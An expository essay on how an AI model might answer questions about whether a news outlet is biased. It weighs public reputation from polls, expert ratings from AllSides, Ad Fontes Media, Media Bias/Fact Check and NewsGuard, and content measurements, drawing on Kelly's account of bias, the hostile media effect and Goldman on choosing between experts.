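# How an AI should answer contested questions about institutional bias

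## What "is this outlet biased?" asks

People ask language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whether an institution is biased. The institution may be a court, an encyclopedia or an outlet, meaning a newspaper, broadcaster or news site taken as a whole. Researchers have studied outlets most. Well-informed people give opposite answers, partly because they mean different things by "biased". The models' replies matter to a fair number of news readers. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,102 American adult citizens, 10% said they had got news from ChatGPT in the past month, as did 16% of those under 45.

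Suppose a user asks a model whether the New York Times is biased. The model could answer from reputation, that is, from how the public or a named part of it regards the paper:

Americans see the Times as one of the most liberal major outlets, and their trust in it differs by party. In May 2026 its net trust (the share who call it trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy) was 73 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

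It could give an expert rating instead, a score from trained raters who follow a written method. Ad Fontes Media's *The New York Times Bias and Reliability* supplies one:

Ad Fontes Media scores the Times at −7.82 on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and labels that score "skews left". It gives the paper 40.85 out of 64 for reliability, where scores above 36 are generally good.

A measurement is a figure computed by a stated procedure from content, behaviour or audience data. Two examples are a UCLA result that the rating company AllSides cites on its *New York Times* page, and Rothschild, Tohidi and Watts's analysis of the paper's choice of stories, in their piece *New York Times* for the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector.

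A 2005 study from UCLA found that the paper's news pages lean left. Another team calculated that in 2024 the paper treated Joe Biden's age as 10.9 times as important as Donald Trump's, which is unexpected for a left-leaning paper.

Or the model could set out the arguments and stop:

Critics on the right cite the paper's wording and the fact that it has endorsed no Republican for president since Eisenhower. Critics on the left say it helps Republicans by treating unequal conduct by the two parties as equal. Defenders reply that its reporting is accurate and its opinion pages are a separate operation. How much each point matters depends on what you want from a newspaper.

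These answers do not contradict one another, but each on its own would leave a user with a different impression. Each has defenders as a general policy for models. A model could report only how people regard the institution, defer to professional media raters, or give the figures and the method behind them. It could also describe the dispute and withhold a verdict, meaning a direct statement of whether the outlet is biased, which way and by how much. Choosing among these policies requires some idea of what the user has asked.

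### A departure from which norm?

In *Bias*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) proposes that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", a general account he calls norm-theoretic. An extract from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly traces the term to lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball with lead so that it would curve. Nobody can say how far such a ball curves without knowing the straight path.

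A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the definition with a criminal court. The court's standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. It sometimes fails because evidence is faulty or someone misjudges it, and such scattered failures are not bias. The court is biased if its failures run in one direction because the judge thinks defendants from one racial group are probably guilty.

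Two people who disagree about the Times may disagree about whether it departs from a norm, whether its departures form a pattern, or whether newspapers ought to follow that norm. Counting articles can help find departures and patterns, but it can't show which of journalism's several norms is right. The Blog of the APA's *Why the News Can Never Be Neutral* (2025) recounts how Columbia's journalism school came to teach objectivity as a core value, and how the ideal of the reporter as a neutral witness, which the journalism professor Jay Rosen calls "the view from nowhere", took hold. It also quotes the CNN correspondent Christiane Amanpour, who said that the only side she took was the truth. Loyalty to the truth calls for different coverage from neutrality between the parties when one party is more right than the other.

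In an invented example, candidate A makes 30 false statements in a month, candidate B makes 10, and a newspaper has room for 20 fact-checks. Equal treatment would mean 10 on each candidate, while treatment in proportion to their false statements would mean 15 on A and 5 on B. The paper runs 12 on A and 8 on B. A reader who believes in equal treatment sees a bias against A, and a reader who believes in proportion sees a bias in A's favour, though both have counted correctly. The Times faces both complaints. Rothschild and colleagues describe a growing concern in 2024 that mainstream outlets were giving "false equivalence" to the two sides, and they treat it as a serious pro-Republican bias. The older and more familiar charge is that the paper favours Democrats.

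Reputation is also harder to interpret because of a point Kelly makes about disagreement. If a newspaper's reports regularly contradict a reader's firm political beliefs, and the reader thinks those beliefs are true, then from the reader's standpoint the paper keeps getting things wrong in the same direction, which is a systematic departure from accuracy. Kelly concludes that reason often requires us to see those who disagree with us as biased, even when we know nothing about their psychology or why they believe what they do. In a later paper, *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), he uses the same account to explain why an accusation of bias so often draws a countercharge.

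Surveys of trust largely fit this argument. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the Times, and Republicans were much more likely to distrust it than to trust it. The pattern was reversed for Fox News, which 56% of Republicans trusted and 64% of Democrats distrusted. These figures would be roughly the same whether the Times was accurate and Republicans were mistaken or the other way round, so on their own they are weak evidence about whether the paper departs from any norm. An accusation of bias is stronger evidence when the accuser's disagreement with the paper doesn't explain it. For example, AllSides notes that Daniel Okrent, then the paper's own public editor, wrote in 2004 that its coverage of some social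 issues did have a liberal bias.

### Bias, slant and inaccuracy

Kelly's definition of bias is somewhat broader than ordinary usage. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule: whenever a defender slides sideways into an attacker's path, he calls the foul on the attacker. He makes this mistake equally often against both teams. His errors are systematic, but most people would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as habitual mistakes in long division. He replies that he is offering an "explication", which picks out the theoretically interesting notion close to the everyday one and may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks Kelly's definition differs too much from ordinary usage for this reply to work.

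For news outlets, another of Kelly's ideas avoids most of the difficulty. He observes that many biases break a symmetry by treating like cases differently. A newspaper that gets percentages wrong in stories about both parties is inaccurate, and it is also biased if nearly all its errors favor one party. An outlet can also be biased without making any errors, because a selection of true facts can mislead, as it would if a paper reported every crime by immigrants correctly and ignored everyone else's. Reporters can also be wrong without being biased, when they follow good evidence that later proves misleading. The *Notre Dame* reviewer's example is the people who once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun went round the earth.

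Slant, by contrast, is an outlet's position on a left-right scale relative to some comparison group, and it carries no claim about what is true or fair. A newspaper may sit to the left of the average American because the newspaper is wrong about something, because the average American is, or because the two care about different things. People who disagree about a newspaper's bias can often agree on its slant. For AllSides' *New Data Solidifies New York Times Bias Rating* (2020), over 2,000 people rated news content without knowing which outlet it came from. Lean Left was the most common rating for the Times among raters in each of four groups: left, lean left, centre and lean right. Only those who placed themselves firmly on the right most often rated it further left. In a later round, AllSides' *Rating Bias New York Post and New York Times Oct 2022* (2022) places the Times modestly left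 of centre, with an average rating of −1.32 on a scale from −9 to +9.

Philosophers disagree on whether "bias" can be used neutrally in this way. Kelly thinks the word has an innocent sense, as when we call a coin biased. Selim Berker, in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any such sense, and Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Either way, a user who reads that the Times "is biased" will probably take it as an accusation, so a model that is reporting only the paper's position on a scale does better to call it a slant.

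### The parts of the question

Even once the terms are defined, "the Times" is too broad for one answer. AllSides rates its news pages Lean Left and its opinion pages Left. In *New York Times (Opinion)*, AllSides also describes the editorial board's stance as Far Left, though it adds that editorials at any paper take sides. That caveat matters because, as Kelly's remarks on social roles explain, whether someone is biased can depend on their role. A judge who is convinced of the defendant's guilt before the trial is biased, but a witness who is convinced because she saw the crime is not. An editorial board has at most a weak duty of impartiality between candidates, while a political reporter has a strong one. Seventy years of endorsements therefore show much about the opinion pages but little about the reporting.

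An outlet's bias can also differ from that of its staff. Kelly points out that biased parts can make up an unbiased whole, as partisan columnists might if an opinion page ran them from opposing sides, and that a group can be biased even if none of its members are. For example, a newsroom of scrupulous reporters could still produce slanted coverage if they all found the same subjects interesting.

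Bias in the news pages might lie in which stories editors choose, which sources reporters quote, how they word things, or what they get wrong. D'Alessio and Allen, whose list appears in Wikipedia's *Media bias*, distinguish gatekeeping bias (which stories get through), coverage bias (how much space each side receives) and statement bias (whether the outlet's own words favour one side). An outlet can lean different ways on each. Media Bias/Fact Check's *New York Times* page, another expert rating, finds the paper's story selection typically balanced and its wording mostly left-leaning. Rothschild and colleagues see the problem in story selection, which they find tilted against the Democratic candidate in 2024. A reader could accept both that the paper's wording leans left and that it paid lopsided attention to Biden's age.

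An answer also applies only to a particular topic, period and country. Okrent's concession covered some social issues but not taxes or foreign policy. His concession and the UCLA study are both more than twenty years old. Outlets change editors and owners, and public opinion can shift quickly. YouGov found that net trust in CBS among Democrats fell by 32 points in the year to May 2026. In all these ratings, "left" means left in the United States, and the same articles might look centrist to a reader in a country where both main parties support public health insurance.

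The answer also depends on the benchmark, the standard that a measure treats as unbiased. Shearer and colleagues use the average American adult, and place each outlet by the party and ideology of its audience, not by its content. People who regularly get news from the Wall Street Journal are slightly to the left of the average adult. But most of the 30 audiences are also to the left of the average adult, many of them much further, so the Journal's audience is probably somewhat to the right of the typical audience on the list. Other researchers have used members of Congress as the benchmark, comparing the think tanks members cite, or the phrases they use, with those in the news.

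### How a model comes to a view

A model's view of an outlet, meaning what it tends to write when someone asks about it, has up to four sources. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text may include some of the outlet's own articles, and it includes much that other people have written about the outlet, such as encyclopedia entries, poll reports, rating pages and columnists' complaints. A model that learns to continue sentences about the Times picks up its reputation, whether or not the model has learned anything about the articles.

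Later training, on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give to its replies, mostly affects whether the model offers a verdict, hedges or declines. Developers often steer this stage with written rules. A company that builds a product on the model can then add a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A sentence there about political topics may change the answer without adding any information about the paper. Many models can also search the web, and then the reply depends heavily on which pages the search returns.

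Search is a less independent check than it seems. The pages it finds about the Times are likely to be the same rating pages and polls that were in the training text, or close copies of them. A model that recalls that the paper leans left and then finds a page to that effect may be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### Shared benchmarks and independent judgement

The choice between the four policies depends largely on two questions that evidence can settle. One is whether measurements of the same outlet share a benchmark. If they do, measurements that agree support one another, at least one is wrong when they disagree, and a model could fairly report a typical figure. If one measurement sets zero at the average member of Congress and another at the average outlet, a left result and a right result may both be correct, and their average is meaningless. That would weaken the case for reporting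 measurements, at least without their benchmarks, and strengthen the case for giving only the arguments. Expert ratings have a similar problem, since a score near zero from Ad Fontes Media can mean minimal bias, equal balance or a centrist bias.

The other question is whether a model can judge an outlet independently of its reputation. If the model only repeats what its training text contained, its verdict adds nothing to a poll and may be more misleading, since the user may take it for a fresh opinion. It would then be more honest to report the reputation and name the people who hold that view. The model's judgement is useful if it comes from reading a sample of articles and does not depend on the outlet's name. AllSides' survey design suggests a way to test this, which is to have the model rate the same articles with and without the outlet's name and compare the scores. The test is imperfect,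 because a model may recognise the Times from its house style or from having seen the article before.

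## The case for reporting reputation

A model has learned what people think of CNN, and it could report that most Democrats trust the network and most Republicans distrust it. People in both parties could accept this answer and check it against a poll.

Different polls about the same outlet can agree closely. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Shearer and colleagues found that 58% of Democrats trusted CNN as a source of news and 14% distrusted it, while 21% of Republicans trusted it and 58% distrusted it. (Each group includes independents who lean towards the party.) Subtracting distrust from trust gives +44 among Democrats and −37 among Republicans, a gap of 81 points. In May 2026 YouGov put the gap at 85 points, although it worded its question differently and used an opt-in panel, whereas Pew had recruited people by randomly sampling home addresses.

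Reputation also passes on experience that the user lacks. The philosopher Gloria Origgi argues in *What is Reputation?* that people learn quickly because others have already evaluated the information that reaches them, so that it carries a "reputational label". In *It's all about reputation now*, Origgi cites Friedrich Hayek's remark that we all benefit from knowledge we do not possess. A subscriber who has read a county newspaper for twenty years may know which local employer it never criticises. A newcomer can learn this from her in a minute instead of reading several months of back issues. No research team has counted that paper's stories and probably none will, so a model that reported only measured bias could not tell the newcomer about it.

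Sometimes reputation is what the user needs. A charity that wants to cite a newspaper in a leaflet for voters of both parties should know which papers both parties trust. In YouGov's poll, only 10 of 48 outlets were more trusted than distrusted in both parties. Many of them, such as Forbes, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, are known for business news. This list would be more useful to the charity than a precise measurement of each paper's slant.

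### What an honest report contains

Readers can check a report of reputation only if it includes which group was polled, what share of that group holds the view and when the poll was taken. The share who distrust an outlet matters as much as the share who trust it. Shearer and colleagues found that more Republicans trusted CNN (21%) than the Tucker Carlson Network (14%), but a model that gave only those two figures would mislead readers, because 58% of Republicans distrusted CNN and just 6% distrusted Carlson's network. Only 37% of Republicans had heard of Carlson's network, so most had no opinion of it.

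The wording of the question can matter even more. In September 2026 Gallup and Pew Research Center both asked Americans about the news media in general. Gallup found that 33% trusted the mass media, including 50% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Pew found that 62% trusted the information they got from national news organizations, including 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans (*Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, 2026). Gallup asks how much people trust the press and broadcasters to report "fully, accurately and fairly", and counts only the top two of four answers, at least in the previous year's poll (Gallup, *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*). Pew asks about the information that national outlets provide and counts everyone who has at least some trust in it, which is a lower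 threshold. A model could therefore write, truthfully, that half of Republicans trust the national news or that about a fifth trust the mass media. Both polls found that trust rose over the year, overall and among Republicans, and Gallup's own account attributes the rise mainly to Republicans (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*).

Poll dates matter because reputations can change faster than newsrooms do. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least some trust in national news organisations fell from 70% in early 2016 to 35% in June 2021. It then rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, and was 44% six months later. Donald Trump's return to the White House is a more likely explanation for the rise than better reporting, which is unlikely to have improved that much over one winter and then got worse.

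CNN's own circumstances have changed since Shearer and colleagues asked about it. In February 2026 Paramount Skydance, the owner of CBS, struck a deal to buy CNN's parent company, as Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) notes. In September CNN was in court against a White House ban on some outlets. An honest report of its reputation, with the numbers and their dates, might run:

CNN's reputation differs between Democrats and Republicans. In March 2025, Shearer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that 58% of Democrats trusted CNN as a news source and 14% distrusted it. Among Republicans, 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. YouGov found a similar gap in May 2026, and its respondents were more likely to call CNN liberal than conservative. Both polls came before CNN's court fight with the White House. They measure what people think of CNN, not how accurate or balanced its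 coverage is.

### What the respondents are judging

Someone who tells a pollster that CNN is untrustworthy may be reacting to its coverage, its name or their own politics. Two experiments kept the coverage the same to separate these causes.

The first study used news reports about a massacre in Beirut in September 1982, when Lebanese militiamen killed hundreds or possibly thousands of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians. Much of the argument at the time was about whether Israeli forces had allowed it. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers identical samples of the major American networks' coverage (*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, 1985). Both groups rated the programmes, and the people responsible for them, as biased against their own side. According to PsyBlog's *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*, there were 144 viewers. They were Stanford undergraduates,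 some with moderate views and others whom the researchers had recruited from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations.

Vallone and colleagues trace this "hostile media phenomenon" to two mechanisms. Partisans disagreed about what fair coverage would look like, because they disagreed about which side had the better case. They also noticed and remembered different things in the coverage, so they were partly judging different content.

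Polling only people who know the subject would probably make things worse. Lee Ross, who co-wrote the study, said in Newswatch's *Two views of the same news find opposite biases* (2006) that the best-informed partisans were the most likely to see bias against their side. His explanation is that they know more history that could justify their side's actions, so they notice more of it missing from the coverage.

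The study supports Kelly's argument about disagreement, and it means that a group's complaint about an outlet is weak evidence of a fault in the coverage. But it doesn't fully explain CNN's reputation, because both groups of students thought the coverage was hostile to their side, whereas Democrats trust CNN by a wide margin. Slanted coverage is one possible reason the network appeals more to Democrats. So a lopsided reputation is some evidence of slant, though poor evidence of inaccuracy.

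The network's name may also affect how biased people think a report is. Baum and Gussin (2008), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked people to evaluate a balanced news report about the 2004 presidential election. They told some participants that it came from CNN, others that it came from Fox, and the rest that it came from a fictional television station. The content was the same each time, so only the label could produce a systematic difference between the groups. *In the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that people's perceptions of bias depend on outlets' brand names and the reputations those names carry.

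Reporting an outlet's reputation reinforces it. A viewer who has heard that CNN is liberal sees liberal bias in a neutral report and tells a pollster so. A model then repeats the poll to the next viewer, who watches CNN with the same expectation. This can also keep people from seeing evidence that would change their minds. A Washington State University dissertation, *Are perceptions of media bias an effective shortcut?* (2009), used surveys and experiments to show that people reject news from sources they consider biased even when the item contains no sign of bias.

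It can be reasonable for these viewers to judge a report partly by its label. If a network has earned its reputation over many years, a viewer is right to be suspicious of a story she cannot check. Baum and Gussin's experiment used a single balanced report, and viewers might notice a strong slant repeated over hundreds of broadcasts, whatever the label. Still, a poll counts a viewer's suspicion as if it were a new observation of the coverage.

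Many respondents have seen little of the coverage. Shearer and colleagues found that 20% of Republicans regularly got news from CNN, while 58% distrusted it. Even if every regular user distrusted CNN, about two-thirds of the Republicans who distrusted it did not regularly get news there. Among Democrats, 18% regularly got news from Fox News and 64% distrusted it, so at least 70% of those who distrusted it were not regular users. Some of them may watch occasionally, or may have stopped watching because of what they saw. But describing these polls as a summary of viewers' experience overstates how much of the coverage respondents have seen.

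Respondents also learn their opinions from one another. Eveland and Shah (2003) used national survey data to study whether conversation with like-minded people reinforces Republicans' belief that the media have a liberal bias. Shared opinions make a large poll much less informative about an outlet's content. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, then n respondents are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, if r were only 0.1, YouGov's 2,102 respondents would be equivalent to about 10 independent judges of CNN's coverage. All 2,102 would still count toward measuring what Americans think of CNN.

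The cable network MSNBC became MS NOW in late 2025, providing a rough test outside the laboratory. Its programming at first stayed largely the same, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026), but YouGov found that its net trust in May 2026 was 12 points lower than MSNBC's a year earlier, and 24 points lower among Democrats. Some of this drop reflects unfamiliarity, since the share of respondents unsure of the network's trustworthiness doubled from 17% to 34%.

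Unfamiliarity with the new name would not explain a 12-point fall if it affected everyone equally. If people who trusted the network and people who distrusted it had moved to "don't know" at the same rate, net trust would have shrunk by about a fifth. A 12-point fall would then require a starting score of about +59, but the highest score of any outlet in the 2026 poll was +50, for The Weather Channel. The new name therefore probably lost the network a larger share of the people who trusted it than of those who distrusted it. One possible reason is what Origgi calls "proximity bias", in which someone who stands next to a more important person acquires some of that person's reputation (quoted in Boing Boing's *What is reputation?*, 2015). MSNBC may have gained some of its reputation from NBC, whose initials are no longer in the network's name. This is a rough test, because Democrats' average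 net trust in all the outlets YouGov asked about also fell that year, by 6 points.

### "Widely regarded as"

A model could leave out all these numbers and write that CNN is "widely regarded as" biased. The user asked about CNN, not public opinion, so they will probably conclude that CNN is biased. If they object that its coverage is fair, the model can avoid defending the verdict by replying that it was only reporting what others think. The phrase is also very hard to refute, because "widely" could mean a fifth of the public or nearly all of it.

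Whose opinion a model counts can decide its answer. Republicans widely distrust CNN, and Democrats widely trust it. Americans as a whole are almost evenly divided. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 40% of those who had heard of CNN trusted it and 38% did not, according to NewscastStudio. A model could also count only journalists, or professors, or viewers in another country. A developer who wanted to make CNN look bad could have the model report only the views of a group that distrusts it, and every sentence the model wrote could still be true.

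Most of this objection disappears once the model names the group and the poll. "58% of Republicans distrusted CNN in March 2025" is a claim that could turn out to be wrong, and a user who knows about the hostile media effect can discount it accordingly. If the model also gives the Democratic figure, it no longer has to choose between the parties. It still has to choose a poll, and September's results show that this choice can more than double the apparent trust among Republicans, so it helps to quote the poll's question.

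Stopping people from reading a poll as a verdict is harder. The Reuters Institute describes its trust scores as aggregates of personal opinion and "not an objective assessment of underlying trustworthiness". It used to publish them as a bar chart, and despite its explanation, some readers took the chart for a list of the most and least trusted brands. It now prints an alphabetical table and will not say that one brand is more trusted than another when their scores differ by about two points or less. Users will sometimes misread a model's answer in the same way, particularly if the caveat comes last. The model could first say that polls cannot settle whether CNN's coverage is biased, and then give the figures.

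None of this helps much with the county newspaper, because no pollster has asked about it. A model can still name particular people. It might write that a former mayor and two advertisers have accused the paper of protecting a local employer, and that it found no survey of readers. Origgi thinks people need to learn to question and assess a source's reputation, which requires knowing where the reputation came from. If the model cannot name anyone, it should tell the user that it does not know how local readers regard the paper. Writing "widely regarded as" would reflect only an impression from its training text, where a few people who post often can seem to represent the whole county.

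## The case for reporting expert judgement

Many people who tell pollsters they distrust CNN seldom watch it, while expert raters have at least looked at the coverage they score. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) report in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that by July 2026 analysts at their company, Ad Fontes Media, had scored 94,600 articles and episodes and fully rated about 4,770 sources. YouGov's poll covered 48 outlets.

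A written method also lets outsiders check the experts' judgement. If NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, fails a newspaper for not correcting its errors, the editor can produce the corrections. The editor can do little about a survey respondent who calls the paper dishonest. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, analysts seek comment from publishers before failing them, and more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with the company.

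A model that quotes such a rating gives the user a claim they can look up, and it doesn't have to produce its own judgement. But raters' methods differ a great deal, so the model needs information about how they made the rating.

### How four organisations reach a rating

AllSides convenes six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right. They look through an outlet's homepage, headlines, photographs and articles, going back as far as six months, and discuss what they find. Each reviewer then rates the outlet from −6 (left) to +6 (right), and AllSides takes a weighted average. For some outlets it also runs blind surveys of ordinary Americans. For others a single reviewer makes a general assessment, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. When it has several reviews of an outlet, AllSides combines them into one number. In February, AllSides (2026) introduced a newer procedure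 in which six reviewers work separately on a random sample of 15 headlines and 7 full articles.

At Ad Fontes Media, three analysts who describe themselves as left, centre and right read the same article, score it separately and compare scores on a video call. If all three scores are within eight points on both bias and reliability, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores, and if the scores still differ too much, a second panel rates the article. The company rates a news site on at least 15 articles, which staff choose for their prominence. The site's overall score is a weighted average in which very biased and very unreliable articles count for more. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* describes the exact formula as proprietary.

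The weights can change a score a good deal. Suppose a newspaper's sample has ten news reports at −2 and five opinion pieces at −18. The plain average is −7.3. If each opinion piece counts double, the average becomes −10, even though the rating of each article stays the same. Otero and colleagues write that the New York Times skews left in large part because of its opinion section, so the newspaper's overall score of −7.82 is a poor guide to its news pages.

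Media Bias/Fact Check relies more on one person. Researchers, contractors and volunteers may contribute evidence, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and the primary editor has the final say. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets out the bias score as a weighted average of four marks, each between −10 (left) and +10 (right):

- the economic system the outlet promotes (35%)
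- its stance on social issues such as abortion and immigration (35%)
- balance in its straight news reporting (15%)
- bias in its editorials and opinion pieces, including loaded language (15%)

Policy positions thus make up 70% of the score. Straight news reporting makes up 15%, though a user who asks whether a newspaper is biased is probably asking about its reporting. An outlet with centrist policy positions and neutral editorials whose news stories promote only left-wing views would score 0.15 × −10 = −1.5, which Media Bias/Fact Check labels "Least Biased" (−1.9 to +1.9). A newspaper with perfectly balanced news would score −4.25, or "Left-Center", if it got −5 on each of the other three marks. The first outlet is unlikely to exist, since reviewers would probably infer its policy positions from its news. But the label "Left-Center" may describe what a newspaper advocates and have little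 to do with how it reports.

NewsGuard rates sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total, rather than on a left-right scale. One of its journalists marks each site, and at least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review the result. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points and gathering information responsibly is worth 18. The rest cover such things as corrections, headlines, advertising and ownership. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria and passed the other seven would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions".

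Researchers often treat a NewsGuard score of 60 as the line between trustworthy and untrustworthy sites. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* audits the ratings from 2019 to 2024. It finds them reasonably stable since 2022 but warns that this cut-off can distort results because a few high-volume sites, such as Breitbart and Bild, score close to it. The list of criteria a site failed is more informative to a user than its total score.

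### Which ratings measure slant

| Rating | What it measures | What sets the centre or the top mark |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides, bias | Slant | The average judgement of all Americans |
| Otero and colleagues (Ad Fontes Media), bias | Slant | Policy positions of current US elected officials |
| Otero and colleagues (Ad Fontes Media), reliability | Accuracy, and whether content is fact, analysis or opinion | Original fact reporting that other sources corroborate |
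| Media Bias/Fact Check, bias | Slant, mostly on policy | A mixed economy and a balanced stance on social issues |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, factual reporting | Failed fact-checks, sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness | No failings on any of these |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, credibility | Factual record, closeness to the centre, traffic and age | A factual, centrist, popular and long-established outlet |
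| NewsGuard | Reliability and transparency | A pass on all nine criteria |

An outlet with a high reliability score can still have a political slant. NewsGuard's criterion on news and opinion allows a site to push a point of view through its choice of stories if it discloses that view prominently, so an openly conservative or socialist site can score 100.

Some reliability scores also include factors a user would not expect. Ad Fontes Media gives opinion between 24 and 32 points out of 64 and fact reporting between 48 and 64, so a scrupulous commentary magazine will score below an ordinary news agency. Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating gives three points to outlets it calls Least Biased and one point to those it labels Left or Right. If two small new websites had the same "High" factual record, the centrist one could therefore get six points and "High Credibility" while the partisan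 one got four points and "Medium Credibility". A model would be reasoning in a circle if it cited the credibility rating as evidence that partisan sites are less accurate.

### How far raters agree

Different organisations give news sites similar reliability ratings. Lin and colleagues (2023, PNAS Nexus) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. This is good evidence that the raters are detecting something real. It is weaker evidence about how any two mainstream newspapers compare, since a list that runs from hoax sites to news agencies will produce a high correlation even if raters disagree about the order of the papers near the top.

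The organisations' published figures on slant are mostly about their own raters. Otero and colleagues report a standard deviation of about three points between Ad Fontes Media's analysts, which is small on the company's 84-point bias scale. They do not say whether this figure is for scores from before or after the analysts discuss them. If it is for scores from after the discussion, some of the agreement comes from the eight-point rule, which gives analysts a reason to move their scores closer together.

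AllSides' newer procedure removes that pressure, because its reviewers work alone. AllSides first used it in December 2025, on The Bulwark, a site that conservative critics of Donald Trump founded. Four of the six reviewers placed the site at Left on average, and the other two, one from the left and one from the centre, placed it at Lean Left. Its overall score was −3.57. AllSides had previously rated The Bulwark Lean Right, which means at least +1, so the score moved by more than four and a half points on a twelve-point scale. The site may have changed, the reviewers' idea of "left" may have changed, or the old rating may have been poor. Close agreement among reviewers in one review therefore doesn't rule out a very different rating in another.

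### Choosing between experts

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so a model needs other grounds for trusting them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree without becoming an expert. A model that has not read an outlet's articles is in much the same position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, their credentials and what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

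He thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people cannot tell now whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check by looking up. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things has demonstrated expertise to people who could not have made the predictions.

Reliability ratings can build a track record because later events can test them. If NewsGuard warns that a site invents stories, later retractions and court cases may confirm the warning. But no future event will show that the Times's true slant was −7.82. Raters of slant could still make testable predictions, such as how a politically mixed panel will score articles that nobody has rated yet. Until they do that routinely, expert judgement deserves more deference on reliability than on slant.

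Arguments are more useful here than in most of Goldman's cases. He observes that laypeople usually cannot assess an expert's premises, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to settle the issue for oneself extremely unpromising, because experts are much better trained. Their advantage is smaller when the evidence is a newspaper article. For example, one AllSides reviewer marked down The Bulwark for presenting opinion as fact when it wrote that Trump had been "dozing off at cabinet meetings". A reader may object that whether someone fell asleep is a question of fact, and give that part of the rating less weight.

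On competence, both media experts consulted by Poynter (2021) praised the stated methods of AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The raters' interests are harder to weigh. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard both sell ratings to advertisers, which gives them a reason both to be accurate and to look even-handed. If outlets on one side published many more falsehoods, a rater with customers in both parties might be tempted to understate the difference.

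### When raters rely on one another

Goldman is wary of counting how many experts agree. He argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who copies the first expert would agree in either case. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady accepts, though, that deciding by how many experts agree is often a bad idea.

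One media rating can influence another in several ways. When a panel at AllSides considers overriding its own average, it may look at the company's blind surveys, other people's claims that the outlet is biased, and data from academics. Academics in turn use the raters' data. A University of North Carolina project, described in UNC's *Methods and Data*, took most of its political bias scores from the images on Media Bias/Fact Check's pages. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that mention or use its ratings. A university dataset that agrees with Media Bias/Fact Check may therefore not confirm its ratings.

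An outlet's reputation can also influence its ratings. Reviewers in AllSides' newer procedure see full articles in their original format, presumably with the outlet's name on them. Baum and Gussin's experiment with CNN and Fox labels suggests that the name will affect some of the reviewers' scores.

The raters' best reply is that they also read the articles. A reviewer who knows an outlet's reputation can still notice that this week's stories don't fit it, and that is enough to meet Goldman's condition. AllSides' blind surveys are better protected from the influence of reputation, although respondents see only a small sample and no photographs.

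### The raters' politics and their centre

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media try to offset their raters' politics by balancing their panels. Ad Fontes Media asks analysts for their positions on 23 topics and also has colleagues classify them, so it doesn't rely only on how analysts describe themselves. AllSides has also run a blind survey of its own content, which 735 respondents rated Center on average.

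A balanced panel cancels only the biases on which its members differ. Half of Ad Fontes Media's analysts have completed a graduate degree, and their most common backgrounds are journalism, teaching and librarianship. A left-wing librarian and a right-wing librarian may score a tax story differently but share a liking for careful sourcing and a dislike of strident language. These shared preferences help them judge reliability, where careful sourcing is one of the things they look for, but could distort their judgement of slant if outlets on one side are more strident. Media Bias/Fact Check has no balanced panel. As a safeguard, it publishes its criteria and reasons, and it does not claim that its ratings are perfectly objective.

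Even impartial raters would have to decide where the centre is. AllSides bases it on the judgement of the average American, and Ad Fontes Media on the positions of elected officials. Suppose most Americans favour a new tax that one party's leaders support and the other's oppose. An article arguing for the tax could be near the centre by AllSides' standard and well to one side by Ad Fontes Media's. And if the leaders of both parties moved to the right, a newspaper that had not changed would move left on Ad Fontes Media's scale.

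Otero and colleagues accept this. They write that their bias scores describe content relative to the country's current politics, not to a timeless norm. That justifies a slant score well, but it would do little to justify a verdict that the newspaper had become less fair.

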